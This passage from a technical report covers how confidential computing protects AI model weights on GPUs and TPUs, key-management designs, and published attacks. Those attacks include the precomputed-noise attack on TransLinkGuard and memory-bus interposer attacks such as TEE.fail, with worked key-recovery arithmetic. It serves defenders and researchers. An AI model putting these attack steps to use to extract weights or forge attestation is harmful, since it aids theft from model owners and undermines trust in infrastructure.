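The weights are unencrypted in the H100's memory while the model is loaded. The firewall blocks the host's software from reaching them, much as access checks protect the unencrypted data in a processor's caches. NVIDIA relies on the packaging to protect against physical attackers. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU, so there are no exposed wires where someone could insert an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the memory would be difficult and probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

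It is less clear whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts its HBM, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. NVIDIA's white paper covers Blackwell but does not mention HBM encryption. NVIDIA's release notes do state that one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory. That card's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where an attacker can reach the wires more easily. A key owner should assume that HBM is isolated but not encrypted until NVIDIA states otherwise.

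### Two attestations that must belong together

The processor's quote covers the software in the VM but not the GPU. If the company checked only the quote, the provider could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off and read the weights from its memory. The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the software in the VM. If the company checked only the report, the provider could connect a genuine, protected H100 to a VM of its own and have that VM write the weights to disk.

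Checking both is still not enough if they can come from different machines. The provider could present a genuine quote from the approved VM together with a genuine report from a protected GPU in another server, while the VM sends the weights to an unprotected GPU. To rule this out, the software in the VM has to check its own GPU:

1. The VM starts with an approved driver and verifier, which the processor's attestation covers.
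2. The verifier asks for the GPU's report over the encrypted session and includes a fresh nonce. The report then has to come from the GPU that shares the session keys.
3. The verifier checks the signatures, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.
4. The VM requests a quote from the processor. It can include the GPU's report in the hash that goes into the quote's free field: h = SHA-256(nonce, public key, GPU report).
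5. The company checks the quote and recomputes h before it releases the key.

The shared session keys tie the processor to the GPU. They prevent anyone between the two from reading the traffic, but they do not prove that both are in the same server. The company's trust in the GPU therefore depends on the processor's quote. A provider that can forge quotes can also claim to have run an honest verifier, and researchers have used stolen processor keys to pass GPU attestation.

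The company should also check the type of confidential VM. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA requires AMD processors to support SEV but only recommends SEV-SNP, which adds protection against tampering with the VM's memory pages.

Some clouds give the key owner hardware measurements signed by the cloud instead of the hardware maker. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built a service on TDX and an H100 in Google's cloud. Verifiers receive a Google-signed token containing the TDX measurements instead of Intel's original quote. A company that wants protection from Google would have to trust Google to report those measurements correctly.

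### What changed with Blackwell and Rubin

An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so a 140 GB model needs at least two. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and the H100 does not encrypt this traffic. NVIDIA's solution for H100 servers is to assign all eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, to a single confidential VM. This keeps other customers out, but someone who tapped the links could read what the GPUs send each other, such as the intermediate results for a user's prompt. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left the links unencrypted to keep them fast.

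Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and up to eight of them can join one confidential VM. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB model fits on a single GPU.

Blackwell was also supposed to make the staging buffers unnecessary. Under a standard called TDISP, a confidential VM checks a device's identity and firmware and then gives it direct access to the VM's private memory. The hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link, so software no longer has to encrypt each piece of data and copy it twice. The processor has to enforce which devices may access which pages, and under TDX, Intel's module does this. The VM has to trust a GPU in its TCB with more than before, because faulty GPU firmware could use this access to read memory that the VM never meant to send it.

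Both the processor and the GPU must support TDISP, and adoption has been slow. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper described direct access as a future option. Gu and colleagues found that the release notes for a later driver listed only staging buffers for both generations, and that Linux first supported encrypted PCIe links in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, still had to use staging buffers on their B200 server.

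Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 of its own Vera processors and the links between them. Such a rack would remove the dependence on Intel or AMD, but NVIDIA would then make both kinds of chip that have to attest. NVIDIA promises to protect GPU memory but does not say whether the GPU encrypts it.

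### What protection costs

GPUs calculate at nearly full speed in confidential mode because they work on unencrypted data. Delays arise when data or commands cross a protected boundary. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud and measured throughput losses of 4.4 to 7.5 percent. The loss shrank as they processed more requests at once or used longer inputs.

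*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger effects on waiting time. At fixed request rates, it grew by about 21 percent for Mistral-7B and by 27 to 30 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Users could therefore wait longer than a provider expected if it planned its capacity around Chrapek's figures.

Asad and Grunseid's tests explain how the cost can vary so much. They ran the same models on the same B200 server with protection on and off:

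| GPUs | Model | Requests at once | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 16 | Standard | 34.4% |
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 64 | Standard | 38.9% |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | 1 to 32 | Patched | Too little to measure |
| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 32 | Patched | 1.5% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 32 | Patched | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 32 | Patched | 14.4% |

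The standard software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy has to pass through the staging buffer, and the GPU waits for it to finish. The patched software handles the copy in a separate thread so that the GPU doesn't have to wait.

Submitting work to the GPU also takes longer. The processor gives a GPU its work in many small tasks, and Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model and eight requests at once, the processor submitted about 185 tasks to produce the next token for each request. At an extra 12.25 microseconds per task, this should add about 2.3 milliseconds, which matches the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of tasks and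 submitting it as one.

With several GPUs, encryption also reduces the speed of NVLink, the connection between them, by 10 to 18 percent. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for long prompts with short answers. Training requires constant exchange. On eight GPUs, it took 11 to 13 percent longer in most tests and 24 percent longer in one that used a more compact number format.

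Loading the weights is where encryption slows the GPU down most. Asad and Grunseid give two different speeds for encrypted transfers to a B200, so the time to send 140 GB over PCIe is best given as a range:

| Transfer | Speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |
| Encrypted, higher figure | About 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| Encrypted, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |

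These times leave out reading the file from disk and removing the company's own encryption. Using more processor cores does not help, because NVIDIA's software encrypts the data for each GPU on one core at a time. With 16 threads, the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Dividing the model among four GPUs would help, since each would receive only 35 GB and could finish in 3.5 seconds at 10 GB/s.

Even 40 seconds matters little if a server keeps the same model loaded for days. But if the model did not fit in GPU memory and the server had to send all 140 GB again for every token, each token would take at least 14 seconds.

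A company with a small model could avoid using a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama2 7B on Intel server processors, which encrypt their memory. Throughput was about 5 to 6 percent lower with SGX and 5.5 to 11 percent lower with TDX than on the same machine without protection. For small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX, but the costs were equal at about 128 simultaneous requests. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the processors took longer than the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token.

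### What independent researchers could inspect

Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works, but Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, did, using a single H100 with an AMD processor. They first read the GPU's entire register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value. With it on, only 0.02 percent did, from 1,042 locations. NVIDIA does not document what those locations contain, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving them open is safe.

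They then followed the data between the VM and the GPU and found several gaps:

- The GPU and the driver encrypt the contents of management commands but leave the surrounding bookkeeping readable. The host can follow the activity, and might be able to make the GPU repeat or skip commands by changing positions in the queue.
- The time a transfer takes can reveal its approximate size.
- When the GPU erases freed memory, it reports completion through an unprotected signal that the host could alter.

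The researchers reported these gaps to NVIDIA. They do not describe recovering any weights or keys through them.

The parts the researchers could not inspect matter more to a company with weights to protect. The GPU's firmware is closed, and so is the part of NVIDIA's CUDA software that sends a program's data, including the weights, to the GPU. The researchers saw this software fetch its keys and call an encryption library but had to infer the rest. They rated both the secrecy and the integrity of this path as unknown. Their machine also did not support protected use of several GPUs or direct access to the VM's memory, so they could discuss those features only in principle.

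Any flaw in the confidential VM also undermines the GPU's protection. The VM holds the session keys and handles the weights before they reach the GPU, so a hypervisor that can read the VM's memory, as in the Fabricked attack, can obtain both without attacking the GPU.

### Google's TPU 8tx

Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). On November 9, 2026, it announced the TPU 8tx, which AMD calls the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to IT-Online. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* points out that Google's existing documentation said customers could not attach TPUs to confidential VMs.

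The 8tx combines the existing TPU 8t chip with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors. Each TPU has 216 GB of memory, enough for the 140 GB model. SEV protects the VM on the host processor and checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. This resembles the direct access NVIDIA planned for Blackwell. AMD states that weights and prompts stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU is running.

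Google has not explained why it chose AMD over Axion, its own processor. TechRadar suggests the reason is that Google already had a well-reviewed system for confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors but none on Axion. Because the host uses AMD, a key owner has to check it for the fixes to Fabricked and BreakFAST, which both affect this generation of EPYC processors.

TechRadar reports that key security details of the 8tx remain unpublished, though it does not list them. Neither its article nor AMD's announcement explains whether the TPU encrypts its own memory or only isolates it, how the system protects the links between TPUs, or who signs a TPU's attestation and how a customer can tie it to the processor's quote. These questions matter more because Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own datacentres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure,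 argues that the technology makes it harder for such a site's operators to reach sensitive data, but outsiders cannot yet check this claim against a published design.

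## Running encrypted model weights on a provider's hardware, 2024 to 2026

A confidential VM with a protected GPU has enough memory and speed to run a 140 GB model. The model's owner still has to decide where to keep the decryption key, who may inspect the program that uses it, and what that program may send out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for such a system in June 2025. It suits the company in the first example, which wants a provider to be able to run its model but not copy it.

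### From the owner's storage to the TEE

The design relies on a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and decides who may use them. It normally involves two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which never leaves the KMS, encrypts the data key. The weights reach the TEE as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights with the data key and has the KMS encrypt, or "wrap", the data key.
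2. It uploads the encrypted weights and the wrapped key to ordinary cloud storage.
3. A launcher on the provider's server starts the TEE. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so software on the host fetches the files and passes them in.
4. The program in the TEE sends its quote and the wrapped key to the KMS. If the quote is acceptable, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it so that only this TEE can read it.
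5. The program decrypts the weights. If they are going to a GPU such as the H100, it encrypts them again for the transfer.

The KMS handles only a 32-byte key, regardless of the model's size. The storage needs less protection than the TEE because it holds only ciphertext. However, a thief who copies the encrypted file can decrypt it later if the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that weights are large enough to exceed the safe size limits of some encryption methods. AES-GCM, a common one, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single message, so the company would have to split a 140 GB file into at least three pieces.

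Running encrypted weights in a TEE does not protect the readable copy that the company still has from training. A thief might find that copy easier to steal than the one in the TEE. For very sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copy once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE so that even the company never has a readable copy.

### Where to keep the key service

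The most convenient key management service (KMS) is the provider's own, in an account that belongs to the company. Like AWS's service for Nitro Enclaves, it can be set to release a key only to an approved program, but an administrator can change that setting.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who hijacks a company's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which KMS key encrypted them. The attacker then makes a small edit to the key's policy to gain permission to decrypt, and decrypts the weights. The TEE can't prevent this even when it works correctly, because the attack bypasses it.

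The provider runs the KMS and could bypass the policy without hijacking an account, so a company that uses this KMS is trusting the provider with the key.

The company can instead run a KMS on its own machine, where neither the provider nor a hijacked cloud account can change the policy. It then has to build the service securely, verify quotes correctly and protect a connection that crosses the internet.

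The KMS could also run inside the TEE, next to the model. The TEE would generate the key, which would never leave it. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when they stop. A KMS that is always running could hold the key in protected memory, but if every copy stopped at once, nobody could decrypt the stored weights again.

| Location of the KMS | Who could get the key without a valid quote | Main difficulty |
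|---|---|---|
| Provider's service | The provider, or anyone who takes over an account that can edit the policy | None for a company that trusts the provider |
| Company's own machine | Anyone who takes over that machine | Building the KMS and verifying quotes |
| Inside the TEE | Only someone who breaks the TEE or the program in it | Keeping the key through restarts |

A company that wants to hide its weights from the provider has to use its own machine or the TEE. For most companies, their own machine is more practical because they need a trustworthy place to verify attestation quotes anyway.

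Wherever the KMS is, the company should record every release of the key. A server that keeps one model loaded for weeks needs the key only when it starts, so the company can also keep the KMS offline and connect it when a server has to load the weights. That gives an attacker less time to request the key, but an unplanned restart has to wait until the KMS is online.

The company also has to remove old programs from the policy. If version 2 of its program fixes a bug but the KMS still accepts version 1, the provider can start version 1, obtain the key with a genuine quote and use the bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

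### Why the program must hold no secrets

The host can read the program it loads into the TEE, so the reference design uses a generic loader that contains nothing specific to one model and receives the architecture and weights as encrypted data. The same loader can run many models and rarely needs to change, so the company has fewer new measurements to approve.

The loader handles both the weights and the prompts, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the company, the provider and the users to be able to audit its source code. The company and the provider can do so by owning the code jointly, but users can audit it only if it is open source.

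Reading the source code is not enough, because the TEE measures the finished program. Whoever compiles it could add a few lines that write out the weights or log the prompts. A reproducible build closes this gap by ensuring that the same source code always produces exactly the same file:

1. One party compiles the published source code, packages the result and publishes the finished image.
2. The other parties do the same on their own computers and compare their images with the published one.
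3. If the images match, each party calculates the measurement of the image and compares it with the one in the quote.

The parties can check that the code they audited is the code in the TEE by building it themselves and comparing the measurements. Ordinary builds of the same source often produce different measurements for harmless reasons, such as the many tools that write the current time into the file. Every stage therefore has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging it for the TEE. Where that is impossible, auditors can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, which is slower and less certain.

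Matching images do not rule out a poisoned compiler, since everyone who uses it gets the same poisoned program. The parties therefore have to check their tools and where they come from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk by Aumasson and Merino, who showed that the setup for building SGX programs downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

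Most of the code in the image is usually third-party software, such as Python, PyTorch and the operating system. The design guide recommends starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

### Keeping only part of the model in the TEE

Phones, home computers and many servers have a TEE on the CPU but no protected mode on the GPU. Designers have tried to protect models on these machines by running only part of the work in the TEE. Early designs kept a few sensitive layers in the TEE and left most of the model readable. Later designs put scrambled weights on the GPU, while the TEE held the secret needed to use them.

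Splitting a model between an enclave and a GPU can be faster than running it entirely in the enclave. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) split a small four-layer version of LLaMA-2 between an SGX enclave and a GPU. The split model produced 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 entirely in the enclave and 17.40 entirely on the GPU. However, the processor they name belongs to a consumer generation from which Intel had removed SGX, so they may have measured Intel's software simulation of an enclave.

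*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that a common way to speed up designs that only partly shield LLM inference with a TEE also makes them insecure. Its main example is TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the rows of the model's weight matrices in a secret order. The GPU holds the shuffled weights, and the TEE stores the order.

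Suppose the GPU has to multiply a list of numbers a by a matrix W. It has only the shuffled W, so the TEE must shuffle a in the same way. If the TEE simply did so, the host could compare the list before and after and learn the order. The TEE therefore hides a with noise:

1. The TEE adds a list of random numbers m to a, shuffles the sum and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies it by the shuffled weights. The two shuffles cancel out, and the result is aW + mW.
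3. The TEE subtracts mW and is left with aW.

This is secure if m is fresh each time. But then the TEE has to calculate mW itself, which is as much work as the multiplication the scheme is meant to avoid. Instead, the TEE can prepare a few noise lists in advance, such as ten, and store the product of each with W. For every new request, it multiplies the lists by random factors and adds them up to get m. It can then combine the stored products in the same way to get mW with little extra computation.

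The noise looks random, but it always comes from the same ten lists. With a single noise list of three numbers, the attack fits on paper. Let the list be (1, 2, 4), and let the secret order turn it into (4, 1, 2). The host controls what the GPU sends to the TEE, so it can choose a:

- It sends (0, 0, 0). The TEE picks the factor 3 and returns (12, 3, 6). The host now knows that the shuffled noise is always a multiple of (4, 1, 2).
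- It sends (1, 0, 0). The TEE picks the factor 5 and returns (20, 6, 10). The first and last numbers fit 5 × (4, 1, 2) = (20, 5, 10), but the middle number is one too high. The shuffle therefore moves the first number to the second position.

The host repeats the last step for every position until it knows the whole order. For LLaMA-3 8B with ten noise lists, the full process took 14,346 requests per layer, ten to learn the noise and one for each of the 14,336 positions.

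| Model | Time to recover one layer's secret order |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, recovering the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours on the single processor thread that Saini and colleagues used. The recovered model scored exactly the same as the original on a set of mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because the thief no longer needed the TEE. Using more noise lists made the attack take proportionally longer but did not stop it.

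The attack also defeats the tamper checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. Their TEEs mix test inputs that have known answers into the real data to detect false results from the GPU. These test inputs are also combinations of a fixed set, so the host can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, which is reasonable because the flaw is mathematical and does not depend on the hardware. Their TransLinkGuard result applies to a version that prepares its noise in advance, which they argue any version fast enough for a large model has to do. With fresh noise, their SGX server took 187 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, compared with 3.61 seconds with prepared noise.

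Whether SecureInfer has the same weakness depends on how it generates its masks. A company that can rent an H100 or newer GPU has little reason to take the risk, since it can keep the whole model inside the protected area with a modest loss of speed.

### Leaks that isolation does not stop

Even when the whole model is in a TEE, the program that runs it can leak secrets. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' machines, treats several such leaks as out of scope, including those caused by vulnerable inference code inside the confidential VM or by an application that logs its users' data.

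The host can send the program malformed files, or false answers when the program looks up an internet address or opens an encrypted connection. A bug in how the program handles any of these might let the host run its own code in the TEE.

Logs can also expose secrets. Developers routinely record requests and errors to find out why a service failed, and the provider can read a log file outside the TEE as easily as any other file. Prompts are the secrets most likely to end up in logs, but a crash report that includes the program's memory could contain weights or the key.

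A customer can also copy a model's behaviour without seeing its weights by training another model on many of its answers, which is called distillation. A TEE does not prevent this, because the customer is supposed to receive the answers. Nayan and colleagues defended SecureInfer against such copying by keeping layers in the enclave and slightly randomising its outputs. In their test of these defences, the attacker's copy matched 56.4 percent of the original's tokens. The attacker saw only the answers, so the randomising must have provided the protection in this test.

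AI service providers usually rely on monitoring to limit how many requests each customer can make and to block patterns that look like distillation. This is harder if the company has promised to hide prompts from itself, because it can't read them to check for those patterns. It could put the monitor inside the TEE, but if the monitor keeps its request count in a sealed file, the company has to guard against rollback.

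### What RAND's highest security levels ask of a TEE

RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed security and AI experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
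| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND asks for confidential computing from level 4 up, "when available", and sets three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and be the only place where that key is stored, which effectively means running the KMS inside the TEE. It must also run only signed, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

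In 2024, RAND noted that TEEs on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA still excludes such attacks, so its GPUs do not meet the first condition. RAND also doubted that a standard cloud service could reach level 4, because the developer's machines would need at least a separate room.

At level 4, the cables out of the protected area must also be too slow to carry the weights away. RAND suggests limiting total output to 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though it calls for more research on the figure. For the 140 GB model, that is 7 GB a year, or about 220 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, all users together would get about 55 tokens per second. A two-terabyte model could produce about 800 tokens per second, still very little for a public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were workable.

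They agreed much more on confidential computing and overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step, although RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time.

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what level 5 would require. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers and datacentre companies. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

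The draft keeps the weights in what it calls a "Weight Enclave". This is a group of machines in one building, not a TEE, and it belongs to a network with no connection to the outside. The AI chips in it must:

- block the host from their memory without relying on the host's software
- encrypt what they send to each other
- resist physical tampering with their processing cores and memory
- run only signed code.

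Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short because they depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. They also describe an attack that code signing does not prevent, in which someone combines permitted operations to copy data out. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, is meant to solve both problems by taking the main processor out of the TCB and attesting the order of the AI chip's tasks.

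Under this standard, a TEE does not replace control of the building. The draft bases its facility requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, and it requires vetted staff. Its main use case is a developer whose models do AI research internally and who has no outside customers. A company could not run its model at level 5 on a machine owned by a provider it does not trust.

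Current practice is probably well below this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was a personal estimate, as developers do not publish their levels.

### Proprietary models on customers' machines

The hospital from the earlier example wants to run a vendor's model in its own server room. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for this. Many organisations use Kubernetes software to distribute their applications across servers in packages called containers. The design places these containers in small confidential VMs, so the hospital can use its existing tools without rewriting its applications.

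The vendor delivers the model encrypted. A key broker outside the VM checks evidence from the processor and the GPU before it releases the decryption key. The broker can pass some of this checking to online services that NVIDIA and Intel run, but the vendor then relies on those services too.

Who runs the key broker matters as much as the location of the KMS in a cloud. If the hospital ran it, a hospital administrator could approve a program that prints the key. NVIDIA gives the job to a separate "key-release authority" with no control over the host or the VM by default, and acknowledges that the design does not protect against a dishonest administrator at that authority. The vendor could run the broker itself or agree with the hospital on an independent organisation to run it.

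NVIDIA asks for less openness than Pattern Labs and Anthropic do. It argues that the parties do not need full access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, measurements, network connections and logging rules. It recommends code reviews or reproducible builds only where the stakes are high. But it also states that its design cannot protect against a malicious VM image supplied by the model's vendor. The hospital can still restrict the VM's outgoing connections, which makes it harder for a malicious program to send patient records out.

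It is less clear which developers already release their weights this way. NVIDIA's announcement lists 14 partners, including Red Hat, Dell, Cisco and Fortanix, but does not name a developer whose proprietary model runs on the design. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a guide to building such a system and does not describe how Anthropic runs its own models. The two working examples it cites, one on AWS Nitro Enclaves and one on an H100, were built to protect users' prompts.

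A vendor that sends its weights to a customer has to consider the threat model's exclusion of physical attacks more carefully than one that rents servers in a large cloud, because the customer can open the machine at any time.

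## Attacks on the memory bus, 2024 to 2026

The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory modules, the removable boards that hold the memory chips. Everything an enclave or confidential VM keeps in memory crosses these wires as ciphertext. An interposer is a circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or alter the traffic.

Many developers of TEE services assumed that such attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, tapped the bus to record the addresses an enclave used, which travel unencrypted. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite that work for a cost of around $170,000 and call the figure vastly overestimated. Between December 2024 and September 2026, academic researchers published five attacks that used much cheaper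 equipment:

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | TEEs affected | What the attacker gained | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation reports | No freshness |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | Contents of SGX enclaves, forged SEV-SNP attestation | No freshness |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Server SGX | Attestation keys | Deterministic encryption |
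| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel's signing keys, and keys inside SEV-SNP guests | Deterministic encryption |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Contents of TDX guests, forged TDX measurements | No freshness |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. All five attacks require control of the host's software and normally some physical access to the machine, both of which a cloud provider has.

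### BadRAM and false size information

Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, which the firmware reads when the server starts. BadRAM changes the stored size. If a 32 GB module reports 64 GB, the processor sends addresses that are one bit longer than the module can use, and the module ignores the extra bit. Data written at 37 GB therefore ends up in the same memory cells as data written at 5 GB. Two addresses that lead to the same cells are called aliases.

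SEV-SNP's table of page owners treats the two addresses as different pages, even though they reach the same memory. A guest can own the page at 5 GB while the hypervisor owns its alias at 37 GB. The hypervisor copies the guest's ciphertext through the alias and puts it back after the guest has changed the data. The guest still reads through its own address, so the tweak is unchanged and the old data decrypts correctly. The researchers forged attestation reports by replaying an encrypted measurement this way.

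The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. An attacker normally needs physical access to the memory module once, but some modules leave the chip unlocked, so an administrator can rewrite the chip with software.

KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says that Intel and AMD have since implemented software fixes. The firmware can check for aliases at startup, for example by writing to one address and seeing whether the data at another changes. This works against BadRAM because its aliases already exist when the server starts.

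### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM, published on September 30, 2025, uses an interposer that costs less than $50 to create the aliases after the startup check has finished. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that a microcontroller on the interposer connects two of the memory module's address wires to ground, which forces them to 0. With four-bit addresses, forcing the first bit to 0 would turn 1010 into 0010, so both addresses would lead to the same cell. The memory behaves normally until the attacker switches on this connection.

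The results were worse for SGX than for SEV-SNP. Server SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key. The operating system can copy the ciphertext of a victim's page, then give that physical page to an enclave of its own and put the old ciphertext back. The key and address have not changed, so the attacker's enclave reads the victim's data in plaintext. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving every guest its own key, but Battering RAM could still forge a guest's attestation.

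WireTap, published around the same time by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records the traffic on the memory bus. An attacker builds a dictionary of ciphertexts for known values, then looks for matches when an enclave handles a secret. Intel confirmed that both WireTap and Battering RAM could be used to attack SGX attestation keys.

Among Intel processors, both attacks were limited to third-generation Xeons, because newer ones use DDR5 memory. The Battering RAM interposer does not work with DDR5, although its designers expected that a more advanced one might. On October 28, four weeks after the two attacks became public, the WireTap group published TEE.fail, which showed that newer servers were vulnerable too.

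### How TEE.fail recorded DDR5 traffic

Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the signals with a logic analyser, an instrument for debugging digital circuits. The model was cheap because it was outdated, and it was not designed for DDR5. They had to slow down the memory bus so that the analyser could keep up.

The equipment could watch only one of the server's 16 memory channels. Intel's processors spread data across the channels, so an enclave's secret would usually be on one the attackers could not see. The memory traffic also shows nothing while a value stays in the processor's caches, a difficulty that Lee and colleagues had already described. TEE.fail uses the host's control over the machine to solve both problems:

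1. The attackers work out which physical addresses belong to the watched channel.
2. They change the operating system so that it puts the enclave's relevant pages at those addresses.
3. They stop the enclave at chosen points by blocking access to its pages, as in the attacks of 2015.
4. They flush the caches, which forces the data out onto the memory bus, and record the ciphertext.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that says this attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives 15 minutes. Needing either amount of time would not be much of an obstacle to someone who already works in the datacentre.

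### From repeated ciphertexts to a signing key

The main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, which signs the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX using the ECDSA signature scheme. For each signature, the enclave chooses a new secret random number k and multiplies a fixed public point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it splits k into short groups of bits, prepares a table with one entry for each possible group, and looks up the entries it needs.

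Constant-time code reads the table in a way that hides which entry it selects. But it then has to store that entry to use it, and the same entry at the same address always has the same ciphertext.

Take groups of two bits, so that the table has four entries. The attackers know what the entries contain because the program computes them from a public point. Suppose the dictionary shows these ciphertexts for the address that the attackers are watching:

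| Group of bits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of the entry | A | B | C | D |

If the interposer records C and then D, the groups are 10 and 11, so the secret number k is 1011 in binary, or 11 in decimal.

The comparison works only at one physical address, which is another reason the attackers need to control where the operating system puts the enclave's pages.

Once the attackers know k, the private key d follows from the signature. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

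s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

where h is the hash of the signed message. Real ECDSA does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, but the attackers can still solve for d:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r

For example, let h = 5, r = 4 and s = 3. If k = 11, the private key is (3 × 11 − 5) ÷ 4 = 7. The values h, r and s are public, so the private key is secure only if every k stays secret. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

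The TEE.fail paper claims the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX system that was fully patched and had Intel's "UpToDate" status. The tests used fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6.

### Forged quotes and unprotected GPUs

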